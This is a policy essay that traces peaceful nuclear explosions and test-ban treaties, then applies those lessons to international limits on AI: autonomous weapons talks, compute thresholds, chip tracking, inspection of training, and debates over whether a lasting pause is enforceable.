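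The treaty did not forbid the canal, but it made the project more expensive and harder to approve. In the earlier formula, cleaner explosives raised C, the cost of building, although the AEC would have needed them for safety anyway. Renegotiation raised both K, the cost of seeking permission, and q, the chance of refusal, because any change to the treaty needed Soviet consent.

In 1970 the commission advised the government not to base any decision about canals on nuclear excavation becoming available. The treaty was only one obstacle. Panama and the United States had drafted but never ratified an agreement to build a sea-level canal, and the fallout would have been a problem for people in the region with or without a treaty. The commission preferred a canal dug with ordinary machinery, but nobody built that either, which suggests that demand for a new canal was weak.

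General Atomics began Project Orion in 1958 to design a spacecraft that would drop nuclear explosives behind it and be pushed forward by the blasts. A thick plate would take the force of each blast, and shock absorbers would spread out the jolt. The World Nuclear Association considers the principle sound and well suited to spacecraft of about 1,000 tonnes. But Orion could not fly without nuclear explosions in space, which the treaty banned however little fallout they produced.

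Work on Orion stopped in 1965, and the World Nuclear Association mainly blames the treaty. Orion also lacked a customer, because NASA had already chosen chemical rockets for its Moon landings and the Air Force had trouble finding a military use for such a large spacecraft. The treaty probably ended the project sooner than lack of money would have, and it has kept anyone from reviving the idea.

### The Soviet programme

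The Soviet Union started its own civil programme in 1965. Nordyke, a former official of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, counts 122 explosions over the next 23 years, while the World Nuclear Association counts 124:

| Purpose | Explosions in Nordyke's count |
|---|---|
| Mapping deep rock with seismic waves | 39 |
| Making underground storage cavities | 25 |
| Increasing oil and gas production | 21 |
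| Producing heavy elements | 13 |
| Making craters, dams and canals | 10 |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 |
| Other | 9 |

Soviet ministries put five of these uses into regular service, so the Soviet Union deployed peaceful nuclear explosions and the United States did not.

The programme began with the Chagan test in Kazakhstan on 15 January 1965. A 140-kiloton explosive, buried 178 metres below a dry riverbed, made a crater 408 metres wide and 100 metres deep. The crater's raised rim dammed the river when the snow melted, and the resulting reservoirs still supplied water for cattle in the 1990s.

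About a fifth of Chagan's radioactive products escaped into the air, and Japan and the United States detected some of them over Japan. This apparently breached the 1963 treaty. When the Americans complained, Soviet officials replied that too little had leaked to spread beyond Soviet territory, and the matter lapsed after a few more exchanges. The treaty had no inspectors or penalties, and the United States was also making craters with nuclear explosions. Soviet planners spoke of building more than 50 such reservoirs, but after Chagan they used the method only in smaller experiments.

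The Soviet Union's main excavation project was a 112-kilometre canal to carry water from the Pechora River, which flows to the Arctic, into the Kama and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. Several hundred nuclear explosives would have dug the central 65 kilometres. Early estimates put the cost at a third to a half that of ordinary digging.

In February 1971 engineers tested the method at the southern end of the route by firing a row of three 15-kiloton explosives, in a test called Taiga. The blast produced a trench about 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, but wet soil slid back in and left it only 10–15 metres deep. The result suggested that nuclear excavation would not suit the southern 35 kilometres of the section, where the ground was similar.

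Taiga also violated the treaty under the strict reading, even though its designers had reduced the fission in each explosive to about 0.3 kilotons. The United States and Sweden detected the debris and protested. If the canal had taken 250 of these explosives, together they would have produced 75 kilotons of fission, at least ten times as much as Chagan.

Soviet officials understood the problem, and in four meetings between 1969 and 1975 they tried to persuade the Americans to replace the detection standard with one based on health. Each government had at some point wanted to dig a canal that the treaty obstructed, but they never agreed on how to relax it. The last Soviet explosion for excavation took place in December 1974.

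### The explosions that stayed underground

The deep explosions continued for much longer because they rarely caused trouble with other countries. Some were also useful. A 2.3-kiloton explosion in salt near Orenburg in 1970 made a cavity of 11,000 cubic metres, which the gas industry used for the next 18 years. Such cavities could also hold gas condensate, a valuable liquid fuel that sometimes contains corrosive hydrogen sulphide and would otherwise need expensive steel tanks.

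The most impressive results came from putting out burning gas wells. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan. Gas escaped at 12 million cubic metres a day, twice what the American Rulison well produced in a month. After almost three years of failed attempts to close the well, engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed within about 35 metres of it, deep inside a layer of clay. They set off a 30-kiloton nuclear explosive there on 30 September 1966. The explosion squeezed the rock sideways and pinched the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. If the rate of loss was constant, about 12 billion cubic metres of gas had escaped by then.

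Engineers used the method four more times, three of them successfully. Nordyke says the failure was in northern Russia in 1981, where the engineers may not have known exactly where the well was, but the World Nuclear Association says it was in Ukraine in 1972.

Production rose by 40–80% in the oil projects for which the Soviet Union published long-term figures. But at the Osinskii field near Perm, radioactive caesium and strontium began to appear in wells in 1978 and spread to about 65 of them over the next decade. Regional refineries refused the oil. *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, another version of Nordyke's study, still concludes that the benefits of oil stimulation and seismic mapping probably outweighed the costs, with minimal risk to the public.

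That judgement depends largely on figures from the ministry that had run the programme. But the programme clearly differed from the American gas wells, because Soviet ministries ordered the explosions and used the products themselves. The government published very little about the explosions until the late 1980s. People living nearby could not object through lawsuits or referendums, and households could not refuse to buy the gas.

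### Article V and India's test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and requires all its other members to give up nuclear explosives of any kind, even for peaceful projects such as digging canals. Gilinsky (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, recalls that these members feared missing out on an important technology. Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without discrimination, at the lowest possible price and with no charge for research and development. American negotiators hoped this would win over reluctant countries such as India, Argentina and Brazil.

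Nobody ever carried out an explosion under Article V. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened an office for peaceful nuclear explosions and held five technical meetings between 1970 and 1976, and the United States studied several projects with other countries. Gilinsky quotes the historian William Burr, who calls the article "virtually a dead letter" because American policy treated civil explosives as if they were weapons.

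India, which had not joined the treaty, took part in those technical meetings and said it was interested in using nuclear explosions to mine copper. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful experiment to study how rock fractures and how to contain radioactivity. American and Soviet engineers had given similar reasons for their own tests.

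Other governments protested that India had tested a weapon, but the explosion itself could not show whether its purpose was military or peaceful. Critics could only point out that India had no civil programme that needed such a test. Raja Ramanna, the scientist who had led the work, acknowledged in 1997 that the device was a bomb, and India openly tested weapons the following year. Whatever its leaders intended in 1974, the test gave India the knowledge it needed for a weapon.

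The motives behind the American programme were also open to question, as India's were. Gilinsky remembers a 1964 briefing at which Livermore's director said its real purpose was to make the public more comfortable with nuclear explosives, so that a president could use them more easily in war. This is one man's recollection sixty years later, and many of the engineers clearly believed in using the explosions for gas wells. But it is a reason to doubt that inspectors could ever have classified explosions by their purpose.

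### The 1976 treaty

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly set aside the question of purpose and limited the size of explosions instead. In 1974 they agreed to keep weapons tests below 150 kilotons. The Soviet delegation wanted a limit of 400–600 kilotons for civil explosions, or none at all, so that the Soviet Union could dig the Pechora canal. But with a higher limit for civil explosions, either side could have tested a large weapon and claimed that the explosion was civil.

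The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the two countries signed in May 1976, therefore limited each civil explosion to the same 150 kilotons. A group of explosions fired together could total up to 1,500 kilotons. If a group exceeded 150 kilotons in total, observers from the other country could visit the site and measure each explosion separately. They would place sensors in nearby holes to track how fast the shock wave moved through the rock, because a more powerful explosion produces a faster one. No earlier American arms control agreement had provided for such visits.

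Both countries could develop new explosives only at their weapons test sites, under the rules for weapons, and not through civil projects. They also still had to obey the 1963 ban on explosions that sent fallout across borders.

These terms would have slowed the digging of the Pechora canal but not prevented it. Soviet plans called for firing up to 20 explosives at once, with a combined yield of up to 3,000 kilotons. Under the treaty, engineers would have had to split the largest groups in two and let Americans observe the explosions.

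Neither side ever fired a civil explosion large enough to require a visit from the observers, because by 1976 the American programme was almost over and Soviet interest in the canal was fading. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, more than two years after the last Soviet civil explosion, though both countries had agreed to respect its limits in the meantime.

### What ended the Soviet programme

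When talks on a complete test ban resumed in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union had swapped positions since 1958. The Soviet Union now had the active programme of civil explosions and wanted an exception for them, which the United States refused. Igor Morokhov, the head of the Soviet delegation and a leading advocate of civil explosions, privately suggested that the two countries might even design and build the explosives together, but the Americans paid little attention.

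Within two weeks, on 2 November 1977, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave way and offered to stop all civil explosions for as long as a complete test ban lasted. He was willing to give up a programme that his ministries valued because he valued the treaty more. But the negotiators could not settle their other differences, and the Reagan administration abandoned the talks in 1981. Without a treaty, Soviet civil explosions continued.

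Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar choice without waiting for a treaty. When he suspended weapons tests in 1985 and 1986 to encourage a worldwide ban, he also suspended civil explosions. The ministries resumed civil explosions in 1987, so at least some officials still wanted them. The last one took place on 6 September 1988. In October 1989 the Soviet Union paused both kinds again. It carried out one more weapons test in 1990 but no more civil explosions.

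Gorbachev's wish for a test ban is the best explanation for the end of the Soviet programme, because civil explosions stopped during both pauses although no treaty required it. The last civil explosion, though, came 13 months before the second pause began. Other pressures were also growing. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, newspapers could report contamination more freely, and in 1989 a mass movement in Kazakhstan demanded the closure of the weapons test site there. The economy was failing, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

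### The 1996 ban and China's option

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion". Two of the five recognised nuclear powers had doubts about including civil explosions. Russia had early reservations about a complete ban, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, but eventually accepted it. China held out until June 1996, when it agreed to give up its demand for an exception if countries could reconsider the question later.

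Members may hold a conference ten years after the treaty comes into force, and the resulting clause lets any member ask it to consider allowing underground civil explosions. The conference will recommend an amendment only if every member agrees, so one objection is enough to keep the ban. Any amendment must also rule out military benefits.

The United States seems certain to object. In its analysis of the clause, reproduced in FAS's *ARTICLE VIII*, the American government said that it knew of no way to exclude military benefits and did not expect to find one. Corden (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, also thinks this condition is impossible to meet. China won the right to ask for peaceful explosions to be allowed, but it cannot do so yet because the ten years begin only when the treaty comes into force.

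### Where the ban stands in 2026

Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty can come into force only after all 44 countries that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore hold it up. The negotiating conference worked by consensus, so when India opposed the text in 1996, supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) calls this an unusual ending. India has still not signed the treaty, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

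Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position. It remains a signatory. The treaty now has 188 signatures but needs ratification by nine more countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The nine are the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt.

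In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) described the order as hard to interpret, partly because the Department of Energy does most of this work. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests rather than nuclear explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting secret tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press).

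The United States accuses China of setting off a very small explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, considers the seismic evidence inconclusive. International inspectors have no right to look for evidence at the site because the treaty is not in force. The agency that maintains American warheads reported that in September it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October the United States was pressing China to agree to such visits. If they included old test sites, the visits might help to settle such disputes.

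Civil explosions are much easier to detect than the tests now in dispute. In 1965 the world's seismic stations missed a Soviet oil-well explosion of 7.6 kilotons, but today's monitoring network can usually detect explosions well below one kiloton. A government would also struggle to hide a new harbour or sell gas from a secret well. Cheating would therefore achieve little, and the main danger to the ban on civil explosions is that the wider test ban will collapse.

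### Whether the treaties caused the end

No treaty ended the American gas programme. Underground civil explosions were still legal when it stopped, and the 1976 treaty would have allowed more of them. The Soviet comparison supports this, since the Soviet Union continued its civil explosions while bound by the same 1963 treaty.

The treaties had more effect on excavation. The United States made its last nuclear crater in 1968 and the Soviet Union in 1974, and the 1963 treaty made a large canal diplomatically difficult for both. But the treaty was probably not decisive. The American canal also faced political and technical objections. Soviet officials kept planning theirs for years after Taiga and gave it up in the mid-1980s, when scientists and officials turned against moving so much water from north to south. That objection would also have applied to a canal dug with ordinary machines.

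Test-ban diplomacy had its clearest effect on the Soviet deep explosions, even though the comprehensive ban did not yet exist. The Soviet leadership gave up a working technique because an exception for civil explosions would have undermined a ban on weapons tests. This was restraint, because the government was trying to reduce a danger to other countries as well as its own. The sacrifice was moderate, because the country could still store gas in steel tanks or in cavities washed out of salt with water, and could map rock with chemical explosives, though less conveniently.

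Peaceful nuclear explosions had already stopped by the time of the 1996 treaty, but the treaty makes them harder to revive. In the early 1990s Russian scientists proposed using a 100-kiloton explosion on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya to melt up to 200 tons of radioactive waste into the surrounding rock. They estimated the cost at $20 million, or about $100,000 a ton. Nordyke thought the idea might have technical merit but saw little will in Russia to overcome the political obstacles, which included the new treaty. A government that tried it today would break a ban it had signed, and other countries would suspect it of testing a weapon.

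## Treaties and other coordinated limits on AI

Limits on AI are harder to agree on than the ban on civil nuclear explosions was, because more governments want AI and its use is harder to observe. Few governments still wanted civil explosions by the time a treaty banned them, and instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from the other side of the world. Some limits on AI are harder to agree on than others. China and the United States have already affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons, but countries that want autonomous weapons disagree with the rest about limiting them. A limit on training frontier AI would require companies and governments to give up something they value highly.

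### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Diplomats have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In 1995, members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies relied on them.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. But members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

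Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from delegates who spoke outside a closed meeting. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

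These countries have a military reason to resist. A drone that needs a radio link becomes useless when the enemy jams the link, so an army without autonomous drones may be at a disadvantage against one that has them. A ban would also be hard to verify. The same drone can attack on its own or wait for an operator, depending on its software, and an inspector who finds it in a warehouse cannot tell which software it will run in a war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that proposals for military AI often target narrow, well-defined capabilities for this reason.

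Supporters of a ban could negotiate somewhere else. Opponents of landmines did so in the 1990s, and their 1997 treaty now has about 160 members. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and five members that border Russia have withdrawn since 2025 because they fear an invasion. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence what its members' companies build, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them. There may still be time to agree on limits. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones have attacked independently in a few conflicts, but that armies have not yet widely deployed drones that can do this.

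### AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold official talks on AI. In September they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

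Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

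In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the September arrangements include no verification or enforcement. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstanding each other, rather than as arms control. Such measures can still be useful. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by mistake, a quick explanation might keep China from treating the intrusion as an attack.

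Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI may be easier to reach in the nuclear field than elsewhere, although governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing automated launch. They have good reason to make this promise because they would give up little. Few leaders want software to decide whether to start a nuclear war, so most would gain little by cheating, and the promise could last without inspections. The main exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for that situation in the 1980s.

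However, a promise that humans will make the final decision does not cover the information they rely on. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An officer who has learned to trust a usually accurate AI system might not question it, even though a human would still make the decision. To prevent this, governments would have to agree on how they test warning systems and train the people who use them, and they would be reluctant to reveal either.

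Bessent's wording also covers less than a ban on autonomous weapons would. A single drone strike is probably not a "major military action", so the United States could reach this understanding with China on Thursday and still oppose binding rules in Geneva on Saturday.

### Slowing frontier AI through American law

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors.

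Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

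Suppose an American company builds a much stronger model every six months. The wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. A foreign competitor that didn't wait would gain 60 to 90 days each cycle, so it would close a six-month gap after two or three cycles. After that, the American company would need the competitor to wait too in order to avoid falling behind.

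David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks has a point about the costs of compliance. Spending $20 million a year on testing would hardly affect Anthropic, but it could ruin a start-up, unless the law exempted small companies. The waiting period, however, would mainly delay companies with the strongest models and help those trying to catch up.

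None of the three main proposals in Congress is law yet. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give opponents of frontier AI a single permit they could try to block. They have no such permit to target now. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would make companies liable for harm to third parties, place government evaluators inside companies, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

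Requiring approval before release would not stop a company from training a model and using it internally. This gap matters if the main danger comes from models that help build stronger ones, or from thieves who copy a model before anyone approves it. Amodei's waiting period and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth address internal use more directly.

### What two proposed limits on training would prohibit

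Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to postpone superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all intellectual tasks), possibly for decades, because they believe that building it with current methods could lead to human extinction.

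Their draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP (short for floating-point operations). A coalition led by the United States and China would:

- prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
- prohibit anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site;
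- prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the training limit is low enough to ban any new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a country persisted in building superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

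*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving governments a "Compute Pause Button". The regime would prohibit training above a threshold that experts would revise regularly. The paper sets no single threshold but notes that regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ FLOP to trigger closer scrutiny.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to make forbidden training physically difficult as well as illegal. Governments would license buyers, limit how many chips manufacturers could produce, and track each chip from the factory. Chips might stop working after a set number of operations unless the owner obtained a new licence, or they might be able to communicate quickly only with a fixed group of other chips. Some of these hardware controls are not ready for use.

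### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

To verify either limit, inspectors would start with the supply of chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and track it to its owner. They would also have to find the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

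A rough calculation indicates how much harder it is to check a low threshold than a high one. Assume that an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, and that it costs $31,000 and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. To finish a training run in 90 days, a developer would need:

| Training run | H100 chips | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | $90,000 | 4 kilowatts |
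| 10²⁴ FLOP | 260 | $8 million | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,600 | $80 million | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 26,000 | $800 million | 36 megawatts |

A 36-megawatt data centre needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, but 260 chips would fit in a few rooms of an ordinary building. A government could therefore check compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP largely by requiring companies to report big data centres and then inspecting them. To check compliance with the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to account for nearly every group of a few hundred chips in the world.

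This explains the rule about clusters of 16 chips. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10²². The rule would therefore make it hard to break the main prohibition in secret, but many people could still carry out smaller runs without the required approval.

### Telling permitted and forbidden training apart

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a monitored data centre were doing. Conventional training spreads one large calculation over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. When a company runs a finished model for customers, each request usually needs only a small group of chips. Inspectors could limit communication between these groups, which would slow large-scale training but have little effect on customers.

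They could also ask the owner to record the work done and then repeat a random sample of it. If an owner had disguised forbidden training as customer requests in 1% of the records, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

This would be a strong deterrent only if the records covered every chip and the inspectors could recognise forbidden work when they reran it. Recognising it has become harder because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding good answers. Making those attempts uses the same kind of calculation as serving customers, and the developer can do the learning step separately. A company could also save the answers it gives customers and train on them later.

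Inspections could also expose secrets. A company would not want foreign inspectors to see its model or its customers' data, and an army would object even more. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in 1958 when they considered opening civil nuclear explosives for inspection. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually report what type of work the chips are doing without revealing its content. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access until such devices are ready.

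Hatz finds that researchers disagree about whether these difficulties are manageable. She cites Baker's study of nuclear arms control, which concludes that countries could verify AI agreements about as well as some nuclear ones if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. No government has yet tested a complete verification system of this kind on a rival's data centres.

### Better algorithms

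Even perfect inspections would not keep a fixed threshold effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year as methods improve. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. One chip would be able to do the work of 16 after

log 16 / log 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress, according to the same estimate.

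Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation. This would keep the rule up to date for a while, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If the computation needed for the same results fell by a factor of three each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in just over four years, and an ordinary office could then hold enough chips to exceed it.

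Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so investigators could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods. But the estimate includes only people, and AI systems increasingly do such research themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would need to control the use of finished models as well as training, but their 2025 draft mostly omits controls on use.

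### Chip controls and distillation

The United States already restricts Chinese AI development without China's consent. Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Chinese companies could previously avoid some of these restrictions by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that a new American rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

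The controls seem to matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign chips entirely. If so, limiting computation can slow a developer that has skilled staff and knows the current methods, as supporters of a training limit assume.

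The same controls could make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own supply chain, though he thinks they are many years behind. Asia Times (2026) describes a common view in China that more restrictions will only speed up this effort. If it succeeds, American allies will no longer make nearly all the advanced chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there.

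The two governments are also arguing over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

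Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would also weaken a limit on training computation. The stronger model's developer has already done most of the computation, so the new model can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities while staying below the threshold. Unless a treaty restricted distillation, people could use the powerful models already available to build better small ones for years after a halt.

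### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, chips are physical, expensive and difficult to make, so governments can try to control them before anyone builds something dangerous. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them. And while a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, others can copy a published trained model without repeating the training that the controls were meant to prevent.

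Hatz lists other differences that affect the politics. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies develop most frontier AI. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do, but experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Many writers have suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities. Hatz finds scepticism in most studies about whether the agency could be copied directly, partly because it has had trouble enforcing its rules.

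In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study in Hatz's review, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

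A halt to AI training could raise the same suspicion. If it left current chip controls in place, China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage in computing power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also lose its lead in AI under their agreement. Each side could therefore see the deal as a sacrifice that helps the other. Sharing access to monitored computing might reduce that problem, but neither government is likely to accept such a deal unless it comes to fear superintelligence more than it fears its rival.

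Scher and colleagues agree that this political will did not exist in 2025. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Even a short agreement between the two could therefore be useful if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

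### Would a lasting halt need a police state?

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that ordinary regulation has stopped progress in whole fields for decades while the rest of society carried on. His main example is American nuclear power, where no reactor begun after 1978 produced power until 2023. Heninger concedes that these dates exaggerate the gap, because they run from the start of one project to the end of another. The gap between construction starts was about 35 years.

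Heninger also argues that research does not simply move abroad when one country restricts it. Innovation tends to depend on a few places with skilled people, capital and reliable laws, and such places are hard to reproduce. Even countries that were never subject to American safety rules still build reactors based on designs from before 1970. He therefore thinks it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop other countries from copying it.

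Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, two critics of an AI pause, are more worried about enforcement. Belrose argues that a global government strong enough to maintain a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would probably require "a worldwide police state" to keep it from eventually failing. Better algorithms might let someone build dangerous AI on a personal computer, and research could move to countries with weaker rules. Barnett would accept strict global control if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he doesn't think there is enough evidence for that.

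Heninger and Barnett disagree less than the phrase "police state" suggests. Heninger reports that Barnett thinks increasingly strict regulation might hold for 50 years, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. Heninger replies that a police state would not last 1,000 years either unless each new generation believed in it. His evidence covers about 50 years, which he considers useful for judging a 100-year pause but not a 1,000-year one.

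Most of Heninger's examples involved less money than AI does. He wrote in 2023 that policymakers could not distinguish the promised benefits of advanced AI from the hype around other technologies. That argument is weaker now that AI companies earn billions of dollars and governments treat the technology as a military advantage. Heninger also acknowledges a problem with one of his examples, since the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them.

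The dispute depends partly on how quickly algorithms would improve during a halt. Suppose a home computer performs a tenth as many useful operations a second as an H100. In a year, it could complete about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, so the computation needed for a run of 10²⁴ would have to fall by a factor of about 630:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until a home computer is enough |
|---|---|
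| 3-fold | 6 |
| 1.3-fold | 25 |
| 1.1-fold | 68 |

If progress continued at the present rate, governments would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers or let the limit fail. Scher and colleagues say that such monitoring would be wrong and might be impossible, so they want to restrict research. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long halt, because money and talented people would move to other fields. The old reactor designs are evidence for his view. But theoretical work on AI costs far less than building a reactor, and faster home computers would shorten all of these periods.
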